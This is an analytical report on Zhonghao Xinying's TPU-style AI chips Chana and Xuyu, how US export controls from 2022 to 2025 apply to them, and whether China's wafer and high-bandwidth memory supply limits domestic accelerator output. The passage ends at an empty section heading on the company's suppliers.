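# Zhonghao Xinying and China's domestic AI chips under US export controls

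## The company, its chips and the US export rules

Zhonghao Xinying (中昊芯英), or CL Tech, is a company in Hangzhou, China, that designs chips for artificial intelligence. Its chips are modelled on the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google developed for its own data centres. The company offers them to Chinese buyers as a domestic substitute for chips from Nvidia, the dominant US supplier. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale of Nvidia's more powerful chips to China. The restrictions help companies like Zhonghao Xinying find customers, but also hinder them by limiting who may manufacture powerful chips for Chinese designers.

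Yang Gongyifan (杨龚轶凡, or Yanggong Yifan in some English reports) founded Zhonghao Xinying in 2018, after working on chip architecture at Google and Oracle. He contributed to Google's second-, third- and fourth-generation TPUs, according to TrendForce's *China’s Zhonghao Xinying Claims TPU 1.5× Faster than NVIDIA A100* (2025), which cites the South China Morning Post. His co-founder and chief technology officer, Zheng Hanxun, had worked at Oracle and at Samsung's research centre in Austin, Texas.

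The company has brought out two chips. According to *中昊芯英*, a July 2026 report in the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), the company sent the finished design of its first chip, Chana (刹那), to a factory in 2023 and later put the chip into production and brought it to market. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site EastMoney, reports that Chana uses a 12 nm process, which was already several years old in 2023, but does not name the manufacturer. The company also built Taize, a cluster that links 1,024 Chana chips. The second chip, Xuyu (须臾), followed on 30 June 2026, together with a new version of Taize.

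The named customers are Shenzhen Unicom and Tianjin Mobile, local arms of two national phone carriers, and Taiji Computer, an IT company listed in Shenzhen. The Securities Times and *我国企业自主研发TPU芯片“须臾”发布* (付, 2026), a report for Science and Technology Daily, both place Chana in several very large computing centres built by these three and others. Neither report gives a number of chips, and both draw on the company's own account, so they count as one piece of evidence. The company also has a reason to present itself well, because TrendForce describes an agreement with investors under which it must complete a stock-market listing by the end of 2026 or face an obligation to buy back shares.

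### What an AI accelerator does

A modern AI model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called weights, in tables called matrices. To process text, a computer converts it to numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Most of the model's computation is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, repeated a huge number of times. An AI accelerator is a chip with thousands of circuits that do this multiplying and adding at the same time.

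Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU contains many small processors that programmers can use for almost any computation. Each processor fetches numbers from nearby storage, computes with them, and puts the result back, so the chip uses a good deal of time and energy on fetching and storing.

A TPU reads and writes data less often because it does the multiplying in a grid of simple cells called a systolic array. In a common arrangement, each cell holds one weight. Input numbers enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right at every tick of the chip's clock. Each cell multiplies the number passing through it by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished totals come out at the bottom. Once full, a grid of 128 by 128 cells performs 16,384 multiplications per tick but needs only 128 new input numbers,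 because each number is used 128 times as it crosses the grid.

A grid like this gives up flexibility to multiply matrices well. It is good at little else, and some of its cells sit idle when a matrix fits it badly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup founded by Google engineer claims to have developed its own* similarly describes the trade-off as stripping out whatever the one job does not need. The contrast with GPUs is less sharp than it used to be, though, since GPUs such as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, also have built-in circuits for multiplying matrices.

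A chip designer produces a set of files, which other companies turn into chips. A foundry does most of this work, building circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* lists the steps as photolithography, etching and deposition. A packaging company then assembles the finished chip and, in most powerful accelerators, mounts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed very close to the accelerator and joined to it by a great many connections. A large model's weights do not fit on the accelerator itself, so it must repeatedly read them from memory outside the chip. If that memory is slow, the accelerator's multipliers sit idle most of the time.

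A Chinese chip designer needs design software, memory, and a foundry, and the foundry needs chipmaking machines. Between October 2022 and January 2025, the US government put controls on all of these.

### October 2022: chips, tools and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants could expect refusal in most cases. A chip counted as advanced if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and if its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, came to at least 4,800. The bureau listed TPUs by name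 next to GPUs, so specialised designs were not exempt.

On its own, this would only have stopped Chinese companies from buying chips. The "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that no American company made, mattered more for a Chinese designer. Under the version for advanced computing, a chip made outside the United States needs a US licence if it meets the performance test, if the seller knows that it is going to China, and if either the chip or the essential equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Foundries everywhere use American machines, so the last condition is nearly always met.

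The bureau also restricted exports of technology from China. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to send abroad the technology for producing such a chip if that technology is the direct product of certain US-controlled software. If files containing that technology leave China without a required licence, US rules bar anyone, including the foreign recipient, from doing anything further with them.

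The 2022 US rules made it harder, but not illegal, for Zhonghao Xinying to have its chip made in China. They required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories above a certain level of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds: 16 or 14 nm and below for logic chips, which do the computing, with fin-shaped or similar transistors; 18 nm and below for DRAM, the ordinary working memory; and 128 layers or more for flash memory. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau judged those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production at Chinese plants. The restrictions would normally cover a Chinese factory able to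 make a 12 nm chip like Chana.

### October 2023: a new measure of performance

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met two conditions, so chipmakers could avoid it with designs that failed to meet one of them. It did not cover a fast chip with slow links to other chips, or a large group of individually weak chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the October 2023 revision as an answer to workarounds in which many smaller chips add up to the power of one restricted chip.

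The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links altogether. In its place came a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The advertised figure in TOPS (or TFLOPS, for floating-point numbers) normally includes that doubling already, so one can multiply it directly by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest product counts.

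Next to TPP the bureau put "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon with non-planar (fin-shaped or similar) transistors. This deals with the smaller chips. Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP, but it halves the area as well, and the density stays where it was. For chips meant for data centres, the thresholds in the 2023 rule were these:

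| TPP | Performance density | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | full |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lighter, with a possible exemption from licensing |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lighter, with a possible exemption from licensing |

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. That gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the main threshold. (Licences for some Nvidia sales to China came later, in 2025 and 2026.)

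Xuyu exceeds the threshold by much more. The company advertises 1,792 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,792 × 8 = 14,336, almost three times the threshold. Its other advertised figure, 896 TFLOPS in mixed precision, gives the same result if the numbers are assumed to be 16 bits long. The rule doesn't require independent measurements, since the bureau assumes the highest value that a manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

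The 2023 rule very probably covers the company's older chip, Chana, as well, though perhaps only at the lighter level. 付 reports that Xuyu's 896 TFLOPS is three times the figure for Chana, which would put Chana near 299 TFLOPS and its TPP near 4,780. That is just below 4,800, but "three times" is surely rounded, so the actual TPP could be above it. The company has also claimed 1.5 times the performance of an A100, and if that refers to the same kind of peak figure, the TPP would be about 7,500. Even at 4,780, Chana would need around 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to get its density under 1.6, far more than an accelerator of its generation would normally have.

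Because Xuyu is over the threshold, Zhonghao Xinying would need a licence to send its design files to a foundry in Taiwan if its engineers had used the US-controlled design software specified in the 2022 rule. The foundry would also need a licence to ship the finished chips to China, and would have to expect a refusal. Taking delivery in another country would not solve the problem, because in 2023 the bureau extended the control to many more countries and denied companies whose ultimate parent is in China the favourable treatment it gave most buyers in those countries. Unless the US government grants an exception, Xuyu has to be made in China.

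Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it relies on "no foreign technology licences", and 付 lists the circuit designs, instruction set and system software as the company's own work. If the company's claim also covers the software its engineers use to lay out chips, the control on sending files abroad might not apply. The control on the foundry would still apply, because it depends on the foundry's equipment, not on who owns the design.

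### December 2024: memory, more tools, more companies

By late 2024, Chinese chip designers had to rely on Chinese factories to make their advanced chips, and the next US rules targeted what those factories and their customers still bought from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled high-bandwidth memory as a separate item for the first time. The bureau did so because advanced AI models need that memory's capacity and speed. The rule cut Chinese designers off from a part they could previously buy even when their processors were made in China. Most of the new requirements applied from 31 December 2024.

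The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which US-controlled exports need a licence.

Two new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking machines were perhaps more far-reaching. The bureau had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying equipment from outside the United States that was made with US technology or contained components that were. One rule covers certain advanced machines bound for China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment but only for particular companies, 16 by Morgan Lewis's count. For this second rule, the bureau advised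 exporters to treat any machine containing an integrated circuit as a warning sign, because some American tool had presumably helped to make the circuit. Nearly all modern machines contain one. Both rules include exemptions for suppliers in countries with suitable controls of their own.

In the same document, the bureau confirmed that a software licence key falls under the same control as the software it unlocks. Chip-design software usually runs only with a key that the customer has to renew, so a designer that already has a controlled program installed cannot count on renewing its key.

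### January 2025: checks at the foundry

All the rules on foreign foundries depend on the foundry knowing how powerful a chip is, but its best source is the designer, who wants the chip made and so has a reason to understate its power. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, the next rule arose from concern that some designers had misrepresented the capabilities and purpose of their chips to foundries.

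The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded with a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025, with compliance due from 31 January. It sets out how foundries and packaging companies are to check that a chip stays below the performance thresholds, and ArentFox Schiff notes that it also broadens the licence requirement for both kinds of company. Its main effect here was to stop a Chinese designer from understating a chip's performance and having the foundry accept the description without checking. That was unlikely to work for Xuyu anyway, given the figures in the launch publicity. It would have mattered more for a chip like Chana, where a small understatement could move the design across a threshold.

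### Is the company on the Entity List?

The export rules described so far depend on what a chip can do. The Entity List applies to named companies and covers more goods. A listed company can need a licence even for ordinary US-controlled goods that any other Chinese company may buy freely.

Zhonghao Xinying is not among the 28 listed organisations whose restrictions the bureau tightened in October 2022. A year later the bureau listed two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, so designing such chips can lead to a listing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* counts 13 entities in that addition. An English-language web search on 6 December 2026 found no page that names Zhonghao Xinying as listed, but this is weak evidence because a small company can be listed without press coverage. Its status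 remains unconfirmed without a check of the list itself.

Whether the company is listed hardly affects the manufacture of Xuyu abroad, because the chip's performance is enough to trigger the licence requirement. But servers need general-purpose processors alongside their accelerators, and engineers need design software. A listing could cut the company off from American versions of both.

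## The case that a specialised design can narrow the gap

Zhonghao Xinying is limited to the factories China has, but it can choose what kind of chip they make. In interviews and speeches in July 2026, Yang argued that this choice matters a great deal because a TPU does more AI work than a GPU with the same silicon. If he is right, a country short of advanced chipmaking can partly compensate through chip design.

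### Yang's argument

Yang told the Securities Times that GPU design is nearly exhausted. Nvidia and AMD have spent thirty years on it and still invest billions of dollars a year, so he thinks only small gains remain, from better manufacturing and better memory. US export controls restrict China's access to both. A newcomer also has to compete with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, which AI developers have built on for well over a decade. The TPU is much younger. Yang dates Google's work on the first one to 2015 and thinks many ways of arranging the inside of such a chip are still untried.

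Yang made the most direct version of the claim at a conference in Shanghai, covered in 金融界's *中昊芯英新一代全自研TPU芯片“须臾”亮相WAIC* (2026). He said that with the same manufacturing process, chip area and hardware cost, a TPU runs large language models faster than a GPU and uses less energy per unit of computing. He said extensive tests confirm this, but gave no results.

The American record supports Yang's general point. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *TPUv7* that the two models they then rated best in the world, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3, had most of their infrastructure for training and inference (running a finished model) on Google's TPUs and Amazon's specialised accelerator, Trainium. ServeTheHome reported that Google specialised further in April 2026, announcing one TPU for training and another for inference. Yang himself cites Nvidia's acquisition of the team and technology of Groq,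 a start-up with a similar kind of design.

But these are all American companies. The compute gap is between US and Chinese developers, and US developers already have TPUs, which Google can have made at the best foundries. An advantage over GPUs narrows the gap only to the extent that the US still relies on GPUs. GPUs are also becoming more like TPUs. In an enthusiastic 2024 report, the broker Huafu Securities concluded that the TPU's strengths had become common trends among AI chips.

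### Where the savings should come from

Most of the mechanisms Yang describes reduce the cost of moving numbers around, as opposed to multiplying them.

The case is based on the systolic array, which uses each input many times once the chip has fetched it. Yang says that Xuyu applies this reuse to attention, the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the tokens before it. He also says that Xuyu reuses data far more than a GPU does, but gives no figure. The difference is one of degree, because a GPU's matrix circuits also reuse numbers within small blocks.

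More on-chip memory helps because the chip can use data stored there without fetching it from slower external memory. Yang told 姬 and 贺 (2026), in *专用芯片破解Token高成本难题*, that GPUs have limited on-chip memory and often fetch data from outside the chip, which takes time and energy. The company enlarged Xuyu's on-chip memory but has not disclosed its size.

However, some of the data is too big to fit on any ordinary chip. For every earlier token, the attention step needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each layer of the model. The chip computes these once and stores them in the KV cache. Yang notes that an AI agent sends the whole conversation history with each request, so a question of about a thousand words can arrive as 200,000 tokens. If a mid-sized model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each, its cache for that request would be 64 ×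 2,048 × 2 × 200,000 bytes, or about 52 gigabytes, which has to be stored in memory outside the chip.

When the next request repeats the same history, the system can look up the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. Yang says that Xuyu finds them more often because the company rescheduled the flow of data through the systolic array. It is hard to see how this would help, because whether an old history is still in storage depends mainly on the amount of memory and on the software that selects what to keep. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang already manage this storage on GPUs.

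Yang also wants to separate reading a prompt, called prefill, from writing an answer, called decode. During prefill the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight it fetches in thousands of multiplications, so the number of multipliers limits its speed. During decode the chip produces one token at a time. For a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. With 16-bit weights that is one operation per byte, so keeping Xuyu fully busy at its advertised 896 TFLOPS would take memory that delivers 896 terabytes a second. The memory of Nvidia's H100 delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second. When the chip serves many users at once, it does more work with each weight it fetches, but memory speed usually still limits it.

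Since the two jobs need different things, Yang proposes pairing one prefill chip with one or two decode chips, and argues that a GPU doing both jobs does neither as well as it could. The reasoning about the workload is sound, but it is less clear that a TPU is needed, because operators already split the two jobs between groups of GPUs using the same vLLM and SGLang software. The company lists an architecture designed for the split as future work, so Xuyu chips presumably fill both roles for now. How well they decode depends on their memory speed, which the company says is much improved but does not disclose.

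The last mechanism is the links between chips. The company says that up to 2,048 Xuyu chips can connect directly, twice the 1,024 it gave for Chana. Yang describes a 3D torus, a three-dimensional block in which each chip has links to six neighbours and the links at each face wrap round to the opposite face. Data for any other chip passes through the chips in between. If the block measures 8 by 16 by 16, the farthest chip is 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 steps away. This layout works well for the regular exchanges between neighbours that training involves. It also saves on switches, and that saving could be large, since 姬 and 贺 put data-exchange hardware at about 40% of a data centre system's cost.

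A full block of 2,048 would have a theoretical peak of 1.8 million TFLOPS. The installations the company has described are about half that size. One in Shangrao, in Jiangxi province, has 1,024 Chana chips in 128 servers, according to an undated English brochure by CL Tech. Another in Hangzhou, built with the local arm of China Telecom and the equipment maker ZTE, has about a thousand TPUs.

### Xuyu beside Nvidia's chips

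Xuyu's specifications come from the company's launch release, which the finance site 中金在线 carried as *中昊芯英正式发布新一代高性能TPU AI专用算力芯片“须臾”* (2026). In the release, "mixed precision" most likely means multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results in a longer format. The table compares these figures with Nvidia's own ratings for three of its data-centre chips.

| Chip | Launched | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | 8-bit peak (TOPS) | Power (W) | 16-bit TFLOPS per watt |
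|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 1.41 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| Xuyu | 2026 | 896 | 1,792 | 600 | 1.49 |

On paper, Xuyu is close to an H100, at 9% slower and about 6% more efficient. It has 40% of a B200's peak performance and two-thirds of its efficiency, and Nvidia's Rubin generation is faster still. 张 and 姬, in *2024年AI芯片创新产品及生态应用揭晓*, list Trillium, Google's 2024 TPU, at 1,836 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, just above Xuyu.

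Nvidia's figures here exclude "sparsity", a feature that doubles the headline rate by skipping zeros. The comparison assumes that Xuyu's figures exclude it too, but the company does not say whether they do. If they include it, Xuyu's comparable peak is 448 TFLOPS.

The company also claims that Xuyu uses 50% less power than "traditional" chips of equal performance. That is about right for the A100. Matching Xuyu's 896 TFLOPS would take 2.87 A100s, which would draw 1,149 watts, and Xuyu's 600 watts is 48% less. Against the H100, the same calculation gives a saving of 5%. The company claims only a 20% energy saving over a GPU server on the same task for a whole server with eight Xuyu chips and a peak of 7.168 PFLOPS.

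Yang credits architecture alone with a factor of at least 1.5 in Xuyu's threefold gain over Chana. Zheng, the chief technology officer, said Xuyu also doubles its computing power by putting two pieces of silicon in one package, which accounts for the rest. The extra silicon makes the chip faster but does little to narrow the gap for a country whose bottleneck is its factories, so the relevant gain is the one from architecture.

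Some of the 1.5-fold gain may also come from a newer manufacturing process rather than from design. A chip's peak depends only on how many multipliers it has and their clock speed. Better data reuse keeps the multipliers busier but cannot raise the peak. If each piece of silicon in Xuyu really has 1.5 times Chana's peak, the company must have fitted in more multipliers or run them faster. A newer process would help with both, but the release does not name the process.

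Chana is better evidence for Yang's case because its process is known. TrendForce reports that it is made at 12 nm, the same class as Nvidia's V100 of 2017, which peaks at 125 TFLOPS. Chana's estimated 299 TFLOPS is 2.4 times that, a substantial gain without a newer process. But the V100 was one of the first GPUs with matrix circuits and gave them only part of its area. Chana also came six years later, and the company has not said how much silicon it uses.

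These figures are all theoretical peaks, and no one outside the company seems to have published a test of Xuyu. The research firm SemiAnalysis has compared Google's seventh-generation TPU with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, by running the same Qwen model on both. Until someone does this for Xuyu, the claim that it is several times as efficient as a GPU in real use rests on the company's word.

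### Was Chana 1.5 times as fast as an A100?

A South China Morning Post article of November 2025 brought the company's claim of up to 1.5 times the A100's performance to English-language readers. Nenni reproduces the article in *AI start-up offers local alternative to Google's TPU*. The chips' peak 16-bit performance does not support this claim, since Chana's 299 TFLOPS is 4% below the A100's 312.

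The most likely source is the brochure, where CL Tech rates Chana at 204 TFLOPS in TF32 and calls this "1.5x faster than global leading GPU". TF32 is a format that Nvidia introduced with the A100, with the range of a 32-bit number but less precision. Nvidia rates the A100 at 156 TFLOPS in TF32, which makes the ratio 1.31. Sparsity does not explain the difference between 1.31 and 1.5. The company says the 1,024 chips in Shangrao deliver over 400 PFLOPS with sparsity, but 1,024 × 204 TFLOPS is 209 PFLOPS. The 204 figure must therefore exclude sparsity, as Nvidia's 156 does. Counting sparsity for both chips also gives a ratio of 1.31.

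The brochure is also hard to reconcile with the launch release for Xuyu, where the chip is described as three times as fast as Chana. Nvidia's chips run twice as fast in 16-bit formats as in TF32. If Chana does too, it reaches 408 TFLOPS, and Xuyu is only 2.2 times as fast. Both documents can be right only if Chana gains less from 16-bit formats than Nvidia's chips do.

The 1.5 could instead be a measured speed on a real model. Yang said in a June 2025 speech that the company had achieved a 1.5-fold performance increase at 75% of the power, on an older process than leading foreign GPUs use. A chip can outperform one with a higher peak if it keeps more of its multipliers busy, which Yang says TPUs do. But in the passages the article quotes, Yang named neither the model nor the test. The peaks support a figure of at most 1.3, and the company has given no other basis for 1.5.

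### Cost per token

Buyers care more about the cost of a million tokens than about peak performance. Yang told the Securities Times that, in customers' internal tests, complete Taize 2.0 servers performed more than three times as well as the previous version. Because the chip's price rose only slightly, he said, a buyer gets more than twice as many tokens for the same money. In Shanghai he said that the hardware for a Xuyu cluster costs between a third and a half as much as the hardware for a Chana cluster with equal computing power. The two statements are consistent if a Xuyu chip costs between 1 and 1.5 times as much as a Chana chip.

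The comparisons with foreign chips are harder to reconcile. The company has variously put Chana's cost per unit of computing at 42% of Nvidia's and 50% of a leading GPU's. If Xuyu's cost is a third to a half of Chana's, it should be 14% to 25% of the same GPU's, but the launch release gives 60% of the cost of "high-end" foreign products. Presumably the company is now comparing Xuyu with a newer GPU that costs less per operation, but it names neither the model nor the price.

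Yang's wider economic claims depend on generous assumptions. He says that halving the computing cost of tokens would lift an AI company's gross margin from 40% to 70%, which is true only if computing is its whole cost of sales. 金融界 also reports a hope of cutting the daily computing cost of an AI agent from $5–10 per user to $0.50, with each TPU generation bringing two to four times better value. At that rate, a tenfold to twentyfold cut would take two to five generations, and the last generation took three years.

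Sales of Chana are weak, indirect evidence against the claim that it beats the A100 at 42% of the cost. Such a chip should sell well in a country that cannot freely buy A100s, but filings cited by the South China Morning Post show revenue of 598 million yuan in 2024 and only 102 million in the first half of 2025, with a loss of 144 million. The evidence is weak because large orders from a few customers can make half-year figures vary widely.

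### The software

Developers write most AI models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. Before a new chip can run them, its maker has to supply a compiler, which translates each model into the chip's instructions, and a library of fast routines for common operations. The company says Taize 2.0 supports PyTorch, as well as vLLM and SGLang for serving models to users and DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM for spreading training over many chips. It also says it has adapted dozens of models, including Alibaba's Qwen series, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax, and that customers can move them over without rewriting much code.

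This is a sensible way around CUDA, because a customer who only wants to run DeepSeek doesn't need everything CUDA can do, and a small team can tune the routines that a few popular models use most. Yang says the company is doing this for the leading Chinese models, and that in most of the uses it has adapted, Xuyu already gives better value per token than leading foreign GPUs. He offers no measurements, and a model that runs on a chip may still run slowly.

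Yang told the Securities Times that software, more than performance, is the biggest challenge for Chinese chips. His company spent only a year and a half building its basic software, compared with Nvidia's decades, and has a long period of optimisation ahead. In Shanghai he said that a new chip's software takes three to five years to mature. Google's experience suggests this estimate is not too pessimistic. More than ten years after the first TPU, SemiAnalysis still described native PyTorch support for running models on TPUs as "upcoming".

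Training will probably be the hardest part. According to the launch release, a block of 2,048 Xuyu chips can train models with trillions of parameters. Three weeks later, 金融界 acknowledged in its account of the company's own event in Shanghai that no Chinese chip supplier could yet take a very large model from training to use without high-end foreign GPUs.

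## The case that factories and memory keep the gap open

A better design makes each chip more capable, but the number of chips depends on factories. An accelerator needs logic dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging capacity to join them. Whichever runs out first limits how many accelerators can be made. Analysts who expect the compute gap to stay open think China's worst shortage is memory and that its logic dies will remain years behind.

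### Wafers and yield

A competitive accelerator needs logic dies made at about 7 nm or better, and SMIC makes nearly all of China's. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Nikkei of fewer than 20,000 wafers for the whole country in February 2026, presumably per month. The first source gives capacity and the second gives output, and they may count different processes, but that hardly explains such a large difference.

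Nikkei's sources also say that China wants to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years. Some expansion is likely, because Chinese factories stockpiled foreign machines before each round of controls and Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, is building its own factories. But more wafers would not make the transistors smaller. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects a gap of about two to one to last through 2030, because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

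SMIC's yield is harder to pin down. ChoZan's *China AI Chips*, a consultancy's blog post and a weak source, gives 20% to 40% for the 7 nm process. A rough calculation lands in the same region. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. For any other die with the same density of defects,

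yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The formula gives a yield of 18% for these dies and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Real yields may be better, since a designer can often switch off a faulty block and sell the chip with the rest working.

The same arithmetic supports the common reply that China can make up for older processes by joining several small dies, or chiplets, in one package. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which around 14 would work, or 143 of the smaller, of which around 50 would work. The smaller dies therefore give twice as much usable silicon per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests this approach could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes. But Huawei still puts only two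 dies in each package, so the 950 has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C. By Epoch AI's figures, a 950 is equivalent to about 0.5 Nvidia H100s, and the older 910C to about 0.8.

### Memory, foreign and domestic

China prepared for the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory by buying as much as it could. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each.

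Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million memory stacks left after 2025, enough for another 280,000 910Cs, and expects it to use them up in 2026. The estimate assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, and that one package in five fails. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would then have used about 1.5 million stacks for 300,000 of the older 910B, which takes four, and 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs.

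Many of the logic dies were foreign too. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. The total of about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what China can make by itself.

Once the stock is gone, China will depend on smuggled memory and whatever its own companies can make, chiefly CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. They think only 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks built from working dies do, for an overall yield of about 25%.

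CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into high-bandwidth memory. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits and earns a better margin. During the worldwide memory shortage, CXMT's gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026). The company's prospectus does not mention high-bandwidth memory, but Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT into making it anyway.

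Press reports on CXMT's progress contradict each other. In October 2025 DIGITIMES mentioned claims that CXMT's yield on HBM3, a generation that Nvidia has used since 2022, was only slightly below Samsung's. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later relayed a Korean report that HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* describes CXMT converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, a share that Wang and colleagues do not expect before 2028. According to The Investor, which cites The Information, CXMT is now making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, which Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit are testing. Small-scale production and customer testing fit the lower estimates better.

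Designers can also try to use less high-bandwidth memory. Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second and is probably closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory of phones and laptops, which CXMT produces in quantity. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters less. In 2025 Patel and colleagues dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale, but Huawei planned 750,000 of the 950PR for 2026, half of its total.

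This gets more out of scarce memory but does not remove the limit, because other chips still have to do the decoding. Yang proposed one or two decode chips for every prefill chip. Even at the lower ratio, Huawei's 750,000 prefill chips would need all 750,000 of the other Ascends that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

### From wafers to finished accelerators

The example below follows one logic wafer and one memory wafer to show how far the two supplies are out of balance. The accelerator is like the Ascend 950DT, with two logic dies of 400 square millimetres and four stacks of eight memory dies. The example uses the yields above and assumes that a memory wafer holds 400 dies.

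| Step | One logic wafer | One memory wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 143 | 400 |
| Working dies | 50 | 140 |
| Stacks built | – | 17 |
| Working stacks | – | 12 |
| Enough for | 25 accelerators | 3 accelerators |

Each logic wafer therefore needs about eight memory wafers. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, so the memory for 2026 comes from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month until December and then increased steadily towards 30,000, the total is about 110,000 wafers, enough memory for 330,000 accelerators. The logic dies for those accelerators would take only 13,200 wafers over the year, or 1,100 a month. Even if SMIC can make no more than 20,000 such wafers a month, Chinese designers would run out of memory after using about 6% of them.

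At a packaging yield of 80%, about 265,000 accelerators remain, and each failure wastes two good logic dies and four good memory stacks. Epoch AI's model, which has some of the same inputs, gives 240,000 for Huawei alone, including memory from XMC, a smaller maker. Packaging is otherwise the least worrying step for now, because China has large, experienced packaging companies and US controls cover fewer of their tools. It will matter more later, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028 with a process only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger packages.

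The result holds under much more generous assumptions. If CXMT gave 20% of its roughly 350,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory for a full year, it would make enough for 2.5 million accelerators. Those would need 8,400 logic wafers a month, still less than half the lowest supply estimate.

Chip designers nevertheless find wafers scarce. Enflame, a Shanghai AI chip designer, wrote in an April 2026 filing to the Shanghai Stock Exchange that wafer capacity was tight and that AI chip companies had to pay deposits to secure it. Much of the shortage comes from phone processors, which are made on the same SMIC lines as AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that demand for these processors has grown since Huawei returned to 5G phones. A small designer can therefore have trouble getting logic wafers even when the country as a whole has some to spare.

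### What is known about Zhonghao Xinying's suppliers

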